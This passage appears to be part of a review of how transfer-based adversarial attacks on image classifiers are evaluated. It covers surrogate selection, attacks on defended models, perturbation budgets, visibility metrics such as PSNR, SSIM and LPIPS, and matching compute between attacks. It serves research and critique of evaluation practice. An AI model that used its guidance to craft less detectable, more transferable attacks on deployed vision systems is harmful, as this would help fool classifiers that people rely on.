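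Training can greatly affect how a model performs as a surrogate or a victim. Li and colleagues note that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. With SE added to the combined baseline, adversarial images made on these models reduce victims' average accuracy to 35.93%, 18.61% and 24.70%, respectively. When the three models are attacked with SGM images made on ResNet-50, ViT-B and DeiT-B keep about 48% accuracy, while BEiT-B keeps 36.82%.

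Even two training runs of the same recipe produce different surrogates. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two surrogates that differ only in their random weights, with the same architecture, algorithm and training data. The experimenters made a matching adversarial image on each surrogate, with identical attack settings, and counted how often the two images had the same outcome on the victim. This control is useful in any comparison of surrogates. If two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 differ by two points, a two-point advantage for another architecture is weak evidence that it is a better surrogate.

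### Undefended and defended surrogates

Most transfer experiments use ordinary, undefended surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that this choice understates the threat to defended victims. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as victims. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

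Their headline numbers come from a two-player game. The defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses one of nine attacks without knowing which model was deployed. The attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate, which the defender wants to keep low. One version of the game limits the attacker to undefended surrogates, and the other also allows defended ones. The table shows the choices that decide the outcome.

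| Attacker's choice | CIFAR-10, undefended victim | CIFAR-10, defended victim | ImageNet, undefended victim | ImageNet, defended victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| OPS, undefended surrogate | 87.59% | 16.89% | 67.96% | 32.01% |
| VNI-FGSM, defended surrogate | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender deploys a defended model whether or not the attacker is restricted to undefended surrogates. A restricted attacker does best with OPS, which gives an error of 16.89%. An attacker who can choose any surrogate does best with VNI-FGSM on a defended one, which gives 29.47%. The defended models have a clean error of 12.28%, so the unrestricted attack adds 17.19 points, 3.73 times the 4.61 points added by the restricted attack.

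On ImageNet, the restricted attacker again uses OPS and gets 32.01%. With a free choice of surrogate, neither player has a single best move. If the attacker always used VNI-FGSM on a defended surrogate, the defender would do slightly better with an undefended model (34.84% against 36.41%), but the attacker could then switch to OPS. At equilibrium, the attacker uses OPS on an undefended surrogate 4.18% of the time, just often enough to make the defender's two options equally good:

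$$0.0418 \times 67.96 + 0.9582 \times 34.84 \;\approx\; 0.0418 \times 32.01 + 0.9582 \times 36.41 \;\approx\; 36.2$$

This is 4.22 points more than the restricted attacker gets. Measured from the defended models' clean error, it is 2.15 times the degradation.

The multiples sound more alarming than the absolute numbers, since even the best attack leaves the defended CIFAR-10 models at about 70% accuracy. They also apply only to defended victims. Defended surrogates are usually much worse than undefended ones for attacking undefended victims. An undefended surrogate adds 71.4 points of error on average across the nine CIFAR-10 attacks, while a defended surrogate of middling robustness adds 20.9. LGV is an exception, adding about 86 points with the same defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, may undo the defence.

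They also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better. Across ten defended CIFAR-10 models of increasing robustness, they found correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and concluded that robustness matters little. But with only ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 is not statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different result for undefended victims. They generated adversarial images on four small architectures, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version, using MIG, a momentum attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested 2,000 images per surrogate on 16 larger models, half of them adversarially trained. Switching from undefended to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended victims from 32.88% to 26.58%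 and that of adversarially trained victims from 48.09% to 13.16%.

Both studies therefore support using defended surrogates against defended victims. Their disagreement about ordinary victims may come from the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues tested RFA, a TA-Bench method whose surrogate is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, on ordinary victims at two budgets. At 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-50 with the combined baseline is the better surrogate, leaving victims at 35.70% accuracy compared with 43.00% for RFA. At 16/255, RFA is better, leaving them at 9.67% compared with 15.30%. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' result at 4/255 on ImageNet and Awad and colleagues' result at 16/255.

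The budget cannot be the whole explanation, because RFA already wins easily at 8/255 with plain I-FGSM (47.49% against 87.79%). A stronger attack procedure therefore reduces the advantage of a robust surrogate. The strength of the defence may also matter, since Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of only 2/255, which leaves those models much less robust than "adversarially trained" might suggest.

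Awad and colleagues also conclude that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another, because 13.16% is the lowest of the four accuracies. But they measured raw accuracy without filtering for correctly classified images, and their adversarially trained models classify only about 50% to 72% of clean images correctly. If clean accuracy were 65% for the adversarially trained victims and 80% for the ordinary ones, the adversarially trained surrogates would have lowered both by nearly the same amount, about 52 and 53 points. The comparison between surrogates is more reliable because both kinds attacked the same victims.

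### Picking a representative panel

Researchers can't test every pair of models, so they need a way to choose a few. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, measured how much the choice of surrogate matters by testing 48 models on 100 ImageNet photographs. They object to success rate as a measure because it can make robust surrogates look better than they are. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a large perturbation, which will fool most weaker models whatever its direction.

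Instead, they take the direction of the perturbation from the surrogate and find the smallest change in that direction that fools the victim. They compare the average size of this change, $D_{\text{transfer}}$, with the averages for a white-box attack on the victim and for an attack that queries the victim 2,000 times. Their score is equivalent to

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{transfer}}}{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{white}}}$$

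A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs no larger changes than the white-box attack, and 0 means it does no better than the query attack. If the white-box attack needed an average change of 0.2 levels, the query attack 10.2 and the transfer attack 5.2, the score would be 0.5. Maho and colleagues excluded surrogates from the victim's own family, which is a sensible rule for any panel meant to represent an unknown victim. The next table gives the results for DI.

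| How the attacker chooses | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Most similar predictions to the victim's | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Best transfer to the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Both criteria (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With one random surrogate, DI does worse on average than querying the victim, even though the method assumes that the attacker can find the exact size of change needed. A benchmark with a single fixed surrogate can therefore overstate or understate the threat. Choosing the surrogate by testing on the attacker's other models requires no queries and gives most of the benefit, so a realistic evaluation could let the attacker do this. Measuring similarity took 200 queries and added little.

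Architecture names are a weak guide to how similar two models are. Maho and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer well between related models, but those from EfficientNet-B0 transferred better to MixNet-large than those from MixNet-medium did. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that architectural similarity does not reliably predict transferability. They propose Adversarial Divergence, which compares the perturbations that two models produce for the same images, and dropping surrogates that are nearly redundant.

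Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a selection rule for organizations that want to test their own model before release. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same images. For each network, the tester builds a matrix of how similar its internal responses are for every pair of images. If the matrices are $K$ and $L$, then

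$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two sets of similarities depend on each other. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the networks tend to treat the same images as alike.

The rule calls for at least one surrogate with a CKA of about 0.55 or more to the tested model, at least one with about 0.35 or less, and more than two surrogates in total, preferably five or more. The similar surrogates represent an attacker who happens to have a close match, while the dissimilar ones are meant to find weaknesses that the others miss. Cox and Bunzel base the thresholds on earlier work that put most pairs of CNNs between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45, so only models near the two ends of that range qualify.

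The evidence that CKA predicts transfer is mixed. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found that complex networks such as DenseNet had lower similarity scores, but that complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) used a different measure and found that FGSM transferred less often between models with less similar features. The correlation was −0.56, which would account for about a third of the variation in transfer success.

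The CKA rule's thresholds compare each surrogate with the tested model but not with the other surrogates, so two "dissimilar" surrogates could be almost identical to each other. Zheng and colleagues' redundancy check would help here. The thresholds come from CNNs, so a tester would need new ones for transformers. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments on whether surrogates chosen by their rule reveal more weaknesses than randomly chosen ones. A direct test would be to pick five surrogates by the rule, draw many random sets of five, and compare the number of images on which each set's attacks fool the tested model.

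## Perturbation budgets and visibility

Two perturbations with the same largest change to any pixel value can look very different, but most transfer comparisons give every attack the same L∞ budget and rank the attacks by success alone. Wang and colleagues, for example, report only success rates at 16/255 and do not include the budget or visibility in their list of fairness problems.

Suppose two perturbations of a 224 by 224 image both have a maximum change of 16 levels out of 255. The first changes all 150,528 channel values by 16 levels, and the second changes only one value in four.

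| | All values move | One value in four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 16 levels | 16 levels |
| Mean squared change | 256 | 64 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | 16 levels | 8 levels |
| L2 norm (0-to-1 scale) | 24.3 | 12.2 |

The first perturbation has four times the energy of the second, yet both count as 16/255. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Zhao evaluation, argues that a single norm may be enough for the small perturbations of white-box attacks but is less informative for the larger ones that transfer needs. It also cites a finding that, among attacks with the same L∞ limit, those with larger L2 norms tend to transfer better. An attack can therefore rise in a ranking partly by making larger changes within the same limit.

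### Four visibility metrics

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) between two images in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The two perturbations above score 24.0 and 30.1 dB. No attack with a budget of 16/255 can score below 24.0.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. According to the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), it runs from −1 to 1, and values near 1 mean that the images are alike. With means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$, covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ and two small constants that prevent division by zero,

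$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

(The appendix of the Zhao evaluation prints a plus sign between the two brackets in the numerator, which anyone reimplementing the metric should correct.)

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds two images to a neural network and measures how far apart its intermediate-layer responses are, so a lower score means the images are more similar. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports scores of 0.006 for re-encoding an image as a near-lossless JPEG, 0.067 for an attack at 8/255, and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Few people would notice that crop, so LPIPS can be fairly high without visible damage.

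FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images instead of two individual images. It summarizes the Inception-v3 features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is an awkward measure of visibility for adversarial images because it uses features from Inception-v3, an image classifier that is also one of the victims in the Zhao evaluation. An attack that transfers to Inception-v3 must change the model's output, and will usually change the features behind that output. FID can therefore rise because the attack works, even if the image looks no worse to a person. LPIPS may have a milder form of the same problem, since Zhao and colleagues compute it with AlexNet.

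### Visibility at 16/255

Zhao and colleagues measured all 23 transfer attacks and the PGD baseline with these four metrics and a fifth, the average colour difference between corresponding pixels. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | 85.7% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
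| DI | 99.0% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| TAP | 77.0% | 25.7 | 0.560 | 0.314 | 84.7 |
| RFA | 77.7% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| BIA | 97.1% | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 230.5 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

PGD has the best score on every metric except SSIM, where two versions of RFA beat it. PGD's PSNR corresponds to an RMS change of about 10 levels, and that of CDA, a generator attack, to nearly 16. CDA therefore pushes almost every pixel value to the limit, while PGD leaves many well inside it.

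The metrics give the most conflicting results for RFA, which has one of the lowest PSNRs in the evaluation but the highest SSIM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its perturbations are smooth, so they change many pixel values a lot but leave the edges and shapes in the photograph largely intact. A paper could present RFA as one of the most visible attacks or one of the least visible, depending on which metric it reported.

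### Human judges and attack identification

Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study. For each of 10 photographs, they paired the adversarial versions from all 24 attacks, including each attack with itself. This gave 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 in total. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples said which image in each pair had higher visual quality, or that the two were similar. They rated the generator attacks worst, which matches the results of most of the metrics.

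The study supports a ranking of attacks, but it doesn't show whether a person would notice any of them. The students compared adversarial images only with other adversarial images, never with the originals, and they knew what kind of flaw to look for. Each pair of different attacks appears on just 10 photographs, too few to separate attacks of similar quality.

Another experiment measured how well a classifier can identify which attack produced an image. The researchers perturbed 500 photographs with each of the 24 attacks, trained a ResNet-18 on 400 images per attack and tested it on the other 100. It identified the correct attack 60.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing, and the correct family 75.6% of the time. It classified the generator attacks perfectly but often confused the input-augmentation attacks with other attacks.

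A second classifier still reached 18.5% using only the victim's five highest-ranked labels for each image. Some attacks push many images towards the same few classes. For instance, the victim labels nearly all CDA images "harp".

This kind of traceability is separate from visibility. DI is hard to identify and looks like PGD, but a program could in principle recognize a pattern that no person can see. The classifiers also had labelled examples of every attack and no unmodified photographs, so the 60.4% figure does not measure how well they detect adversarial images among ordinary ones.

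### Does transfer cost stealth?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may be at odds with transferability, because nearly all transfer attacks score worse than PGD on stealth and the generator attacks are both highly transferable and highly visible. Their results for DI are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. DI fools DenseNet-121 19.4 points more often than PGD, with almost the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Only its FID is clearly worse, and DI also fools Inception-v3 much more often (69.8% against 43.6%), which could account for at least part of the FID difference. DI does need more computation, since it averages gradients over five input copies. TAP is clearly more visible than PGD but gains little transferability. It fools DenseNet-121 slightly less often than PGD and beats PGD by only 5 to 7 points on the other three undefended victims.

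Momentum seems to make perturbations more visible than input augmentation does. In the Zhao evaluation, MI raises LPIPS from 0.175 to 0.290, while DI without momentum raises it only to 0.176. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, using the TransferAttack set-up, which adds momentum to DI by default. LPIPS is 0.155 for PGD, 0.289 for MI-FGSM and 0.296 for DI with momentum. Momentum likely has this effect because it keeps a pixel value moving in the same direction from step to step, so more values end up at the perturbation limit.

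An attacker can use less of that allowance without succeeding less often. Dai and colleagues' method, ST, modifies an existing attack by penalizing its largest change to the image. With ST, MI-FGSM's largest change is still 16/255, but its PSNR rises from 26.9 to 29.5 dB and its LPIPS falls from 0.289 to 0.198. Its average success rate rises slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Dai and colleagues think ST leaves fewer values at the limit.

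They argue more broadly that transfer and stealth appear to conflict because attacks are compared at a single budget. If PGD is less visible than a stronger attack at 16/255 but succeeds much less often, the stronger attack could match PGD's success with a smaller budget. A fair comparison would measure the visibility of both attacks at equal success rates.

Zhao and colleagues' results at 8/255 make a simple version of this comparison possible:

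| Attack and budget | Success on DenseNet-121 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 79.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DI, 8/255 | 91.6% | 33.4 | 0.864 | 0.062 |

With half of PGD's budget, DI transfers more often than PGD and has about a third of its LPIPS. Momentum (MI) improves on PGD much less. At 8/255, MI succeeds on 67.2% of images with an LPIPS of 0.104. Linear interpolation between PGD's results at the two budgets gives an LPIPS of about 0.119 at the same success rate, only slightly above MI's.

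Dai and colleagues ran each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against eight image-quality metrics. PGD's average success rate at 16/255 is only about 32%, and stronger attacks reach that rate at much smaller budgets, where they score better than PGD on the reported metrics. The average includes the surrogate, though. If PGD fools the surrogate with nearly every image, its average on the seven victim models is only about 22%.

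These curves show that a more transferable attack need not be more visible. Within a single attack, however, a larger budget generally still increases both the success rate and the visibility of the noise. The best attack also depends on the victim model. Against DenseNet-121, DI matches CDA's success rate at 16/255 with about half the LPIPS. Against the vision transformer in the Zhao evaluation, CDA succeeds on 82.1% of images at 16/255 and DI on only 36.9%, so DI would need a larger budget to match CDA, and might not match it even then.

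### Rankings that change with the budget

The choice of a fixed budget can also determine which attack ranks first. The next table shows success rates from the Zhao evaluation on two victim models. RFA2 is the version of RFA whose surrogate was trained against L2 perturbations.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | ViT-B, 16/255 | ViT-B, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 53.9% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
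| DI | 99.0% | 91.6% | 36.9% | 20.7% |
| RFA | 77.7% | 22.7% | 73.3% | 17.6% |
| RFA2 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 63.1% | 41.6% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 93.5% | 72.5% | 22.9% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 15.9% |

On DenseNet-121, CDA and DI are level at 16/255. At 8/255, CDA falls below even PGD, while DI loses only 7.4 points. On ViT-B, the same reduction in budget drops CDA from first to nineteenth of the 25 attack versions tested. A researcher who tested only at 16/255 could therefore reasonably recommend CDA, even though its results at 8/255 give little reason to mention it.

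Zhao and colleagues write that their findings about transferability still hold at the smaller budget of 8/255. This is true of several comparisons within attack families. For example, DI still beats the other input-augmentation attacks on all four undefended victims, and GAPF is still the best generator attack on DenseNet-121. But their claim that generator attacks are the best overall does not hold at 8/255. On Inception-v3, RFA2 (73.1%), NAA (59.9%) and FIA (58.4%) all beat the best generator attack, GAPF (49.2%). CDA also falls from second to fourth among generator attacks on DenseNet-121.

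The researchers explain RFA's result by noting that its surrogate was adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, so an attack with that budget has little success on the surrogate that could transfer to other models. They don't explain CDA's collapse. CDA adds much the same pattern to every photograph, and that pattern may need a certain strength to override the picture's content. But GAPF, also a generator attack, loses only 6.1 points on DenseNet-121, so this can't be a general property of generator attacks.

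The results also support Suya and colleagues' warning about large budgets. On DenseNet-121, DI, RFA2, GAPF and CDA are all within 0.6 points of each other at 16/255 but up to 48 points apart at 8/255. Reporting at least two budgets would reveal such differences. This would take little extra work for generator attacks, which only have to clip the same output to a different limit, but iterative attacks would have to be run again.

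### The proposal to use 4/255

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes a stricter main protocol of untargeted attacks at 4/255. At that budget, PSNR cannot fall below about 36 dB. The main reason for the smaller budget is that a large perturbation can damage a photograph's content enough to cause errors in many models, even if those models share no weakness. A high success rate at 16/255 might then measure general distortion instead of transfer.

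The paper used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested seven attacks on 500 images that every model classified correctly. The table gives average success on three victim models, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B.

| Attack | 16/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% |
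| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |

At 4/255, every attack still fools the surrogate with at least 94% of its images. OPS, which transforms the input before each gradient computation, still transfers best by a wide margin. BFA drops from second to fourth, behind MEF and AWT. P2FA's 13-point lead over FAP disappears.

The new order of MEF, AWT and BFA could easily change in another sample, because with 500 images a rate of 8% on a single victim has a standard error of about 1.2 points. At 4/255 the scores cluster near zero, so an evaluator will need more images or a paired test to separate the weaker attacks.

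The evidence for the distortion argument is also incomplete. Size alone can cause some errors, since Ozbulak and colleagues' random alterations of up to 38/255 changed at least one model's prediction for about half of their photographs. But at 16/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fool victims on only 6.2% of images, while those made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fool ordinary victims on 78.5%. The paper presents this as a sign that the usual protocol overestimates transfer, but the result equally suggests that a perturbation's pattern matters far more than its maximum size.

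Adding each perturbation to a different photograph would directly test whether the attack relies on a weakness specific to each image. If the swapped perturbations fooled the victim model almost as often, the attack would be relying on a general disturbance instead. Random noise with the same RMS change would provide a second control, and neither control requires a particular budget.

The paper keeps 16/255 for a second protocol, targeted attacks, because general distortion is unlikely to produce one chosen label. At 16/255, average targeted success is 11.7% for OPS and at most 1.6% for the others. At 4/255, it is 0.3% for OPS and zero for the others, so the paper treats targeted attacks at 4/255 only as a stress test.

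A budget of 4/255 suits research into whether models share weaknesses. It is less suitable for estimating what an attacker could do to an unmonitored website, where slightly grainy images might go unchallenged. A curve over several budgets, including 4/255, would serve both purposes better than a new single standard. For tests of defended models, the norm and budget used to train the defence also matter.

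### Matching attacks on a perceptual score

Another approach is to fix a perceptual score and compare success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities* does this for DiffBreak, an attack that limits LPIPS but not L∞. The paper's own attack, PGDTransfer, had an LPIPS of 0.0258 at 4/255, so DiffBreak was given that value as its limit. Averaged over eight purification defences and the undefended classifier, PGDTransfer succeeded on 80.4% of images and DiffBreak on 58.1%.

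Matching on one metric can favour an attack that optimizes that metric. DiffBreak had this advantage and still lost, which makes the result more convincing. If an LPIPS-based attack had won, the comparison would have needed a second metric, preferably one that neither attack had used.

Matching attacks on a different norm doesn't solve the problem either. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks with equal L1 norms, meaning the same total change, and finds that they can still distribute that change very differently. In its ImageNet tests, attacks that capped individual changes also had lower learned perceptual distance while remaining highly effective.

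An evaluator can instead hold the success rate fixed and compare visibility. Dai and colleagues did this at a success rate of about 63%, with a ViT-B surrogate, comparing OPS combined with ST to three attacks designed to be less visible. OPS with ST had an LPIPS score of 0.042 (lower is less visible), compared with 0.156 for CAME, 0.162 for TESSER and 0.320 for PS Attack. A strong attack with a reduced budget was therefore less visible than the specialized attacks, at least on image-quality metrics. They acknowledge that these metrics don't replace human judgement and that they ran no tests with people.

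### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks recolour a wall or regenerate part of a picture instead of adding small changes to pixel values. An L∞ budget is useless for these unrestricted attacks, because a natural-looking change of colour can move a pixel value by 100 levels. *SCOOTER* defines a successful unrestricted example by three conditions: people still give the image its original label, the model doesn't, and people rate modified images about as real as unmodified ones. The last condition is

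$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\big| \le \Delta$$

where $R$ is a person's rating from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The paper sets $\Delta$ to 0.2, based on how much the average rating of real images varied between simulated groups of participants.

Each participant first passed tests for colour-blindness and comprehension, then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack. Since the images were assigned at random, participants did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. This is closer than a side-by-side comparison to how people see manipulated images in practice.

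*SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, which requires the attacker to show that any difference in average ratings is small. An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because a small or careless study could fail to find a difference and so make any attack look imperceptible. At the 5% level, the equivalence test amounts to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.2 and +0.2. An interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would pass, but one from −0.10 to 0.35 would fail even though it includes zero, because the study would be too imprecise to rule out a noticeable difference.

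None of the six attacks went unnoticed in a test with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, consistently flagged the images from four of the six, so it could serve as a cheap first screen but would miss some attacks that people notice.

The victim was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary model would have required, so the result doesn't show that unrestricted attacks are always noticeable. A fair comparison has to report attack success and human ratings on the same victim, since an attack can look more natural simply by making weaker changes that fool the model less often. Running L∞ attacks at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 through the same rating test would put both kinds of attack on one scale.

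## Matching compute and baselines between attacks

A new attack can transfer better than its competitors because its central idea is good or because it uses more computation. Published comparisons often don't separate these causes. SI, VT and Admix average gradients over several input copies at each step, but the papers that introduced them compared them with DI and TI running on a single copy. Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the comparisons in earlier attack papers to be fair.

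### Counting gradient evaluations

Most of an iterative attack's running time goes into computing gradients on the surrogate. Each gradient takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute how each pixel value affects it. Clipping, resizing and adding noise take little time. The number of gradient evaluations per image is therefore a good measure of compute, and unlike running time, it doesn't depend on the hardware. For an attack with $K$ steps and $m$ input copies per step, the count is $K \times m$.

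| Attack | Gradients per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| DI, one copy | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| DI, 20 copies | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| VT, 20 copies | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

DI with one copy takes the same compute as I-FGSM because it computes the gradient on a resized image instead of the original. VT computes 20 gradients per step, or 21 if the program also computes one at the current image, as in Wang and colleagues' formula. Two attacks that both run for 10 steps can therefore differ about twentyfold in compute.

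Some attacks run an inner loop within each step, so counting steps understates their compute. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced RAP, which first searches for the small change that most weakens the current adversarial image and then computes the gradient at that weakened image. RAP aims to produce an image that still fools the model when the image or the model changes slightly. With the usual settings, the inner search covers 16/255 in steps of 2/255, which requires eight gradients, and the outer step requires one more. Over 400 steps, that makes 3,600 gradients per image, compared with 400 for a plain attack. A late-start version, which skips the inner search for the first 100 steps, needs about 2,800.

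Counting only the gradients computed during an attack leaves out any training done beforehand. The LGV attack (*LGV*, 2022) first trains the surrogate for 10 more passes through its training set. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, this takes 12.8 million gradient computations. That adds 12,800 per image if the attack produces 1,000 adversarial images, far more than the attack's own 50 steps, but only 13 per image if it produces a million. Generator attacks also train once beforehand, so no single per-image figure describes their compute either.

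### DI against VT

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of input copies directly, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim.

| Attack | Input copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

With 20 copies each, DI beats VT by 7.8 points, but a comparison of only the first two rows would show VT ahead by 3.2. More copies helped all five input-augmentation attacks in the evaluation, so an author could make almost any of them appear better than its predecessors by giving it more copies.

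For their main results, they gave each of the five attacks five copies and 50 steps, or 250 gradients per image. The next table shows success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The second column shows input diversity, which they use to explain the ranking. They measure it as the average change in the logit of the model's top class when the attack's augmentation alters a photograph, over 5,000 photographs and 10 runs.

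| Attack | Logit change | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.23 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 0.0017 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI | 0.00039 | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | 0.000091 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | −0.035 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI ranks first and Admix last on all four victim models. TI ranks second on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but VT beats it on Inception-v3 and ViT-B, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that DI and TI always perform best holds for only two of the four models.

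The researchers' view that more varied inputs improve transfer is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. DI has the largest logit change and the highest success rates, and Admix has the smallest logit change and the lowest success rates, which fits their view. However, VT has a smaller logit change than SI but a higher success rate on every victim model. DI's logit change is about 135 times TI's, yet its success rates are only 2 to 7 points higher.

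The measure is also questionable. Admix's negative value means that increases and decreases in the logit can cancel out, so an augmentation that raised it by 5 on half the photographs and lowered it by 5 on the rest would score zero, despite being very disruptive. Ignoring the sign, Admix has the second-largest change of the five, but this may reflect how far blending in another picture weakens the original class more than it reflects diversity. A better test would widen DI's resizing range in stages, keep the gradient count fixed, and check whether transfer rises and falls with the spread of the logit changes.

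The TransferAttack benchmark ranks DI and Admix the other way round. Averaged over the 12 victims in Wang and colleagues' table, Admix succeeds on 53.0% of images and DI on 45.6%. But the benchmark fixes the number of steps, not the number of gradients, and Admix usually uses five or more forward passes per step, according to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022). DEM, which averages gradients over several copies resized in a similar way to DI, reaches 65.5% in the same table. DEM also changes the resizing factors, so it isn't quite DI with more copies, but its result fits the Zhao evaluation much better than DI's does.

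A fixed step count can also make an attack that computes few gradients look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues note that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM, the momentum version of VT, fail to beat it, and they take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers. But two of their examples, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, compute only one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM computes many more. MI-FGSM also computes one, so it is a fairer baseline for them. On the 12 victims, VMI-FGSM averages 48.8%, MI-FGSM 33.1%, AI-FGTM 31.0% and AdaMSI-FGM 34.9%. Compared with MI-FGSM, AI-FGTM still looks worse, but AdaMSI-FGM is a small improvement for the same compute.

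### Plain baselines for VT, IR and TAIG

Two augmentations can be compared fairly when both use the same number of copies. An attack that combines augmentation with another idea needs a different control, because the augmentation alone may account for the gain. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues built baselines for three such attacks. Each baseline used the same type of augmentation and the same number of backward passes per step as the attack, but left out the attack's main idea.

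| Attack | Main idea | Augmentation in the plain baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VT | Correct the gradient using its variation near the image | Uniform random noise |
| IR | Penalize interactions between parts of the perturbation | Random removal of patches of the perturbation |
| TAIG | Follow integrated gradients, which combine gradients along a path of altered images | Scaled pixel values and uniform noise |

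The plain baselines left victims with lower average accuracy than any of the three attacks did. Li and colleagues conclude that these attacks may work because of augmentation and gradient averaging, rather than the ideas their papers emphasize.

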